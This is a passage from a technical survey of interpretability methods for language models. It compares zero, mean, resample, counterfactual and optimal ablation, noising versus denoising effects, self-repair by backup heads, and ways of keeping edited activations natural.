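When researchers replace every MLP layer, they also have to choose what input each replacement receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures. Each replacement can receive the original model's activations or the altered activations, which include earlier replacements' errors. Researchers can also replace one layer at a time. A perfect replacement would do about equally well under all three procedures. An imperfect one can score well on the original activations but fail on the altered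 ones, so a score for a fully replaced model means little unless the researcher names the procedure.

### Finetuning

Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and trained small additions to the model's weights to match the intact model's predictions. For the Gemma SAEs, 15 million tokens of training removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss. In Llama, this training reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven.

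The Gemma result also helps explain why the loss rises. Chen and colleagues trained only the layers after the SAE, which received the same reconstructions as before, and this removed a third to a half of the rise. The information needed for that improvement must already have been in the reconstructions, so that share of the damage came from how the original layers processed an unfamiliar vector rather than from missing information. The share could be larger, because the loss was still falling when training stopped. Hooker and colleagues found something similar when they retrained image classifiers on damaged photographs.

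As with those classifiers, the researcher then studies a different network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, although they found that finetuning brought the model's later activations slightly closer to the original ones. Training only the layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit, so the necessary correction may be fairly simple.

Karvonen finetuned the SAE and left the model unchanged. For the last 25 million training tokens, Karvonen added the KL divergence between the spliced and intact models' predictions to the usual squared error, which cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. A very restricted update to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of this reduction, and combining different kinds of finetuning helped little more. Karvonen takes this as a sign that the methods all correct the same simple error.

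A lower loss didn't consistently make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, older SAEs trained with a penalty on latent size became better at isolating concepts in single latents but worse at a test in which researchers ablate latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active showed smaller and less consistent changes.

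A replacement layer can also preserve the model's predictions better than another that reconstructs the original output more accurately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests replacing MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B with a small selection of their own neurons. At first, the KL divergence was high, and the reconstruction error was larger than that of always guessing the average output. After the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the result, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the reconstruction remained much worse. Further corrections improved the reconstruction without improving the predictions, so some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's predictions.

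## Can a better replacement value remove the problem?

If part of the damage from an ablation comes from the replacement value, one remedy is to use the value that does the least damage. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation, and they used it to find the optimal constants in their comparison of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers. Other researchers take the value from a closely matched prompt, or change an activation and then correct it so that it looks more natural.

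### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done on a task without the component? They measure performance by how closely the altered model's output matches the intact model's. For a constant replacement r, let

g(r) = average over the task's inputs x of loss( f(x with a ← r), f(x) )

The optimal constant r* is the value that makes g as small as possible.

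Their proof that no total ablation does less damage is short. Take any method whose replacement R does not depend on the current input, although R may be random, as in resample ablation. Since R is unrelated to the input, the average loss in the cases where R equals some value r is g(r). The method's overall loss is therefore an average of g over the values that R takes. No value gives a loss below g(r*), so the average can't be lower either:

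average of g(R) ≥ g(r*)

Zero and mean ablation are the cases in which R never varies.

The earlier example, with the output max(0, 2a − 6) + b, shows the difference. Suppose the task has three inputs, on which a is 1, 5 and 7, so the first term is 0, 4 and 8. If the loss is the squared error, the best constant to replace a with is 5, because it makes the first term equal to its average of 4.

| Replacement for a | First term | Average squared error |
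|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26.7 |
| Resample | 0, 4 or 8 | 21.3 |
| Mean (4.33) | 2.67 | 12.4 |
| Optimal constant (5) | 4 | 10.7 |

If the output were linear in a, the mean would be the best constant under squared error. Li and Janson therefore present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

There is no formula for r* in real networks, so it is estimated by gradient descent. The search starts from the component's mean activation on the task, then repeatedly runs a batch of prompts and adjusts the constant slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It may not reach the exact minimum, so the guarantee holds only approximately for the constants it finds.

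### Circuits under optimal ablation

To test a circuit, a researcher needs a constant for every ablated component, and the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. ACDC, which searches by removing connections one at a time, would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit, which is impractical. Li and Janson designed a search that trains the constants alongside the circuit. It gives each connection a probability of belonging to the circuit. On each run, it keeps some connections, ablates others, and sends a random mixture of the original and replacement values through the rest. The gradients for these mixtures indicate which probabilities to raise.

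On the IOI task, this search found circuits containing 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Their KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resample ablation. A small part of the network can therefore reproduce the behaviour better than the older tests suggested.

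The hand-found IOI circuit also looks better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's, whereas under the other three methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuit contains the important components, so the older methods must exaggerate its errors. Their argument assumes that the circuit is nearly right, but Conmy and colleagues have warned that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

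Another concern is that training the constants might teach the model the task instead of revealing how the model already performs it, since the constants for GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers contain about 18,000 adjustable numbers. To check this, Li and Janson compared optimised circuits with random circuits. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

| Circuit | Resample | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
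|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, optimised | 1.779 | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| IOI, random | 6.527 | 4.529 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| Greater-Than, optimised | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Greater-Than, random | 2.109 | 1.010 | 1.785 | 0.900 |

Tuned constants help random circuits, but a random IOI circuit still has about 15 times the divergence of the optimised one. The constants alone therefore can't make an arbitrary set of connections perform the task.

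The comparison is weaker evidence about the optimised circuits. The search chose their connections and trained the constants together, so it may have favoured connections that a suitable constant can put to a new use. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the model had not used for the task, although they doubt that a model has many spare mechanisms for a complex task. A stricter test would run the search on a network with scrambled weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with zero ablation.

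Counterfactual ablation beats the optimal constants on the optimised Greater-Than circuit. The proof covers only replacements that are independent of the input, so this result doesn't contradict it. Li and Janson also trained the constants for this comparison for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000.

### Is the least damage the same as importance?

If two replacements both remove all of a component's information about the input, but one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the difference. This is a good reason to prefer the optimal constant to zero or the mean for measuring lost information. It doesn't settle whether lost information is the same as importance, which Li and Janson concede they don't define precisely.

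Suppose a head writes the same vector on every prompt, and later layers fail without it. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the best constant, which is that same vector, so the head scores zero, as it does under mean ablation.

A tuned constant can also encode a task's usual answer. Suppose one component alone decides whether the model answers "yes" or "no", and the model is always certain. If the two answers are equally common, the best constant gives each a probability of 0.5, and the average KL divergence is 0.69. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the best constant gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the divergence falls to 0.33. At 99% it falls to 0.06. The component's score drops by more than 90% even though it decides every answer in all three cases.

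The component does provide less information when the answers are predictable, but its low score would mislead a researcher looking for the component that produces the answer. Balancing the answers in the task reduces this problem.

The names vary across IOI prompts, so a constant can't supply the right one, but it can still push later layers towards predicting a name. On the Greater-Than task, a constant that favours numbers in the nineties would suit most starting years. The tuned constants can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common, so Miller and colleagues' conclusion that the ablation helps to define the task applies here too.

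Some spoofing may also remain. If a component always passes definite information to later layers, there may be no replacement value that those layers would treat as "unknown", a limit that Li and Janson accept.

They also used optimal constants to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the embeddings of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restoring the original activations of a few neighbouring layers. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. The highest recovery with Gaussian noise was 20.2%. For groups of attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

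Li and Janson describe this as more precise localisation. However, they trained a separate constant for each restored group to bring the restored model's answer as close as possible to the original, so the training itself accounts for part of the higher peak. The low scores for layers 15 to 23 are better evidence, because restoring these layers recovered little even with constants trained to maximise recovery.

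### Optimal constants and optimal baselines

Picard and colleagues also used optimisation to search for a neutral image, but they treated zeros inside the network as "no information" and tried to keep the image natural. Li and Janson do neither, since any constant removes all of the component's information about the input and their search only has to limit the other damage the replacement causes.

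Their definition could be applied to a classifier's whole input, where the optimal baseline would be the image whose output is closest, on average, to the classifier's predictions for real images. With 1,000 equally common classes, the classifier would give each class a probability of about 0.1% on that image. But many images might produce that output, including ones like the doctored picture of a microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues rejected as a baseline. A constant chosen only for its effect on the output may have hidden content of the same kind.

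The closest parallel in input attribution is a learned value that replaces masked words. Li and Janson discuss one method that trains a different value for each sentence, so the value can preserve information about the words it replaces. Another method trains a single value for the whole dataset but uses a second network to choose which words to mask. That network takes the words as input, so its choices can reveal information about them.

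A more direct solution is to train the network to treat a particular value as missing. Dropout does this by setting random activations to zero during training, which makes zero a reasonable replacement afterwards. Li and Janson object that dropout also causes the network to spread each computation over many redundant components, making it harder to explain. As with retraining in ROAR, the test is cleaner, but the network being tested is no longer the one the researcher set out to explain.

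### Matched prompts

Counterfactual ablation reduces spoofing by keeping the two prompts almost identical. If they share every word except the names, most of the inserted activations are consistent with the surrounding ones. Mueller and colleagues give a related reason for basing their benchmark on this method: each component only takes values it would produce on some input.

Li and Janson's results show how much the alignment matters. All Greater-Than prompts use one sentence template, so any two have the same grammatical structure at every position. IOI prompts use several templates, so a random replacement may put the activation for a verb where a name's should be. On IOI, the optimised circuit's divergence under resample ablation is about nine times its divergence under counterfactual ablation, but on Greater-Than it is less than three times (see the table of circuits above).

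A matched prompt, however, hides every component that responds to both prompts in the same way. For multiple-choice questions, some of Mueller and colleagues' counterfactual prompts change only the option letters or the order of the options. Such a prompt can identify components that select a letter, but a component that works out the science behind the answer may do the same on both prompts and show no effect.

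Many behaviours also have no natural matched prompt. Li and Janson give three examples:

- **Negation.** Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position, so patching puts the activation for "a" in place of the one for "city".
- **Order.** Swapping two steps in a set of directions changes the word at nearly every position.
- **Spelling.** A misspelled word may split into more tokens than the correct one, which also shifts the rest of the prompt.

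Counterfactual ablation is harder to use for broader claims. To show that a head plays no part in grammar on text sampled from the training data, a researcher would need a suitable second version of every passage. Optimal ablation needs no second prompt, which Li and Janson consider its main advantage for future work. When a suitable second prompt exists, counterfactual ablation answers a narrower question more clearly and doesn't require training.

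### Natural values can still give two answers

Even with a well-matched prompt, noising (damaging a clean run) and denoising (repairing a corrupted one) can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda explained. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) later gave an exact expression for the difference.

Let Y(rest, component) be the output when the component's activation comes from one prompt and the rest of the model runs on the other. Then

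noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The last line defines the interaction as the difference between the two effects. This difference measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing.

Suppose a component, M, and the rest of the model, B, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is Y = M × B, then Y = 1 requires both (AND). If it is Y = M + B − M × B, either is enough (OR).

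| | Noising effect of M | Denoising effect of M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |

M looks essential by one measure and irrelevant by the other, even though every value in the experiment is natural. A better constant wouldn't help. In the OR case, B is still 1, so the output stays at 1 whatever number between 0 and 1 replaces M. Optimal ablation would also assign M no importance.

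Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's attention heads by both effects. The agreement depended strongly on how similar the two prompts were:

| Task | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (one word switched between singular and plural) | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

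The agreement was even weaker in some larger models with more distant counterfactuals. The correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. Li and Janson found a correlation of 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation on IOI. They used a different metric and included MLP layers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the direction of patching can apparently change a ranking as much as the replacement value.

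### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in component‖ × ‖change in the rest‖ × maximum curvature

The two changes are the differences between the clean and corrupted prompts, measured where the component adds its output to the residual stream. The curvature is how quickly the slope of the output changes, and is zero if the later layers act linearly.

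In the AND example, both changes and the curvature equal 1, so the limit is 1, which equals the interaction. Now suppose the corrupted prompt lowers M and B only from 1 to 0.9. The noising effect is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the denoising effect is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the interaction is 0.01. As the prompts become more similar, the interaction shrinks faster than the effects, and the two rankings converge.

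However, choosing very similar prompts also hides components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in IOI prompts, both versions still contained a repeated name. None of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, ranked among the top 26 heads under noising. With three unrelated names instead, induction head 5.5 ranked second.

The limit also explains why compiled models are poor tests for this problem. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components' effects mostly add up. A search method that recovers a Tracr circuit perfectly may still miss components in a trained language model.

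### Backup heads and self-repair

The IOI circuit contains strong interactions of both signs. The table shows the average change in logit difference for five heads, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
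| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but under noising it ranks only twelfth and head 9.6 even appears harmful. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 show the opposite pattern. Restoring their signal in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the signal is useful only when other heads can act on it. Relying on denoising would therefore miss most of the heads that detect the repetition, while relying on noising would underrate the heads that write the name.

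A negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup, a head that takes over when another fails. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating all three Name Mover Heads together. Earlier researchers had identified four backup heads that behave like Name Movers, and all four have negative interactions. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Head 10.2, whose own interaction is small, did act as a backup. Its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were ablated. Finding such relationships still requires ablating groups of heads, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of heads.

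Group effects also complicate faithfulness tests. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. No single number describes the importance of these heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact.

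Larger models compensate for ablations too. *The Hydra Effect* studies this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, it compares the layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the fall in that logit after resample ablation. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers.

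The researchers found two reasons why ablating an attention layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer had contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit. If another layer adds an extra 4 after the ablation, and the MLP layers subtract 3 less, the logit falls by only 3. These figures are invented, but they match the report's estimate that middle layers restore about 70% of the loss.

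Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because its developers trained it with dropout. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. The compensation also isn't limited to zero ablation, since all the replacements came from real prompts.

Even an optimal constant would not prevent self-repair. It is chosen to change the output as little as possible, so the search may even select values that cause later layers to compensate more. A low score would then correctly show that the model can work without the component, but not how much the component contributes in the intact model.

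### Keeping edited activations natural

Some researchers still change activations but try to keep the result close to what the network normally produces. Grant and colleagues do this for distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns which part of an activation to swap between runs. They add a second training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which compares the altered activation with the average of natural activations in which all the variables already have the values the swap should produce.

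In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this objective brought altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. The benefit was larger in a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes, where a modified version of the objective reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 along the two dimensions that matter. This version also transferred better than ordinary DAS when trained on some classes and tested on others. The researchers did not show the same improvement in a language model.

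The method depends on labels for the variables, and its target is an average of activations, which may not be natural. In Grant and colleagues' example network, the average of two class A activations was not classified as A. They warn that a smaller distance from natural activations does not guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways support this warning, because this distance was a poor guide to which successful interventions had worked for the wrong reason.

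Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learn the natural distribution directly. They trained diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the residual stream of Llama models. During training, they mix an activation z with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) · z + t · noise

The diffusion model learns to predict the direction from the activation to the noise, so it can work backwards from a mixture of the two to a plausible activation. To correct an edited activation, the researchers mix it equally with noise (t = 0.5) and remove the noise in 20 steps. This should remove unnatural details while preserving most of the edit's meaning.

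They tested the method on steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to an activation to make the model write about a topic or adopt a trait. Strong steering often produces repetitive or broken text. The correction made the text more fluent for the same steering effect. Larger diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better results.

Luo and colleagues also spliced corrected activations into Llama 8B without steering. This raised the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They suggest that the autoencoder's outputs are less natural because it has to build them from a few latents. The diffusion model also has other advantages in this comparison, since it has more than three times as many parameters and starts from a noisy copy of the whole activation. Its lower loss doesn't make its output easier to interpret.

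Its activations are also not perfectly natural. On a measure of the distance between two distributions, activations it generated from pure noise scored 5.9, compared with 6.9 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and 2.6 for two sets of real activations.

Luo and colleagues' experiments concern steering and concept detection, not ablation. Applying the correction to ablation could cause the problem Picard and colleagues found with image generators, which put snow back when they filled the gap behind a husky. If an ablation removes a name from the residual stream but leaves other traces of it, the diffusion model might restore the name because that makes the activation more typical. The activation would then be natural, but the ablation would no longer measure what the model under study does without the name.

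The diffusion model also corrects each token's activation separately. The corrected activation at the last token of an IOI prompt could still conflict with the activations at earlier tokens, and later attention heads use all of them. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together as a next step.
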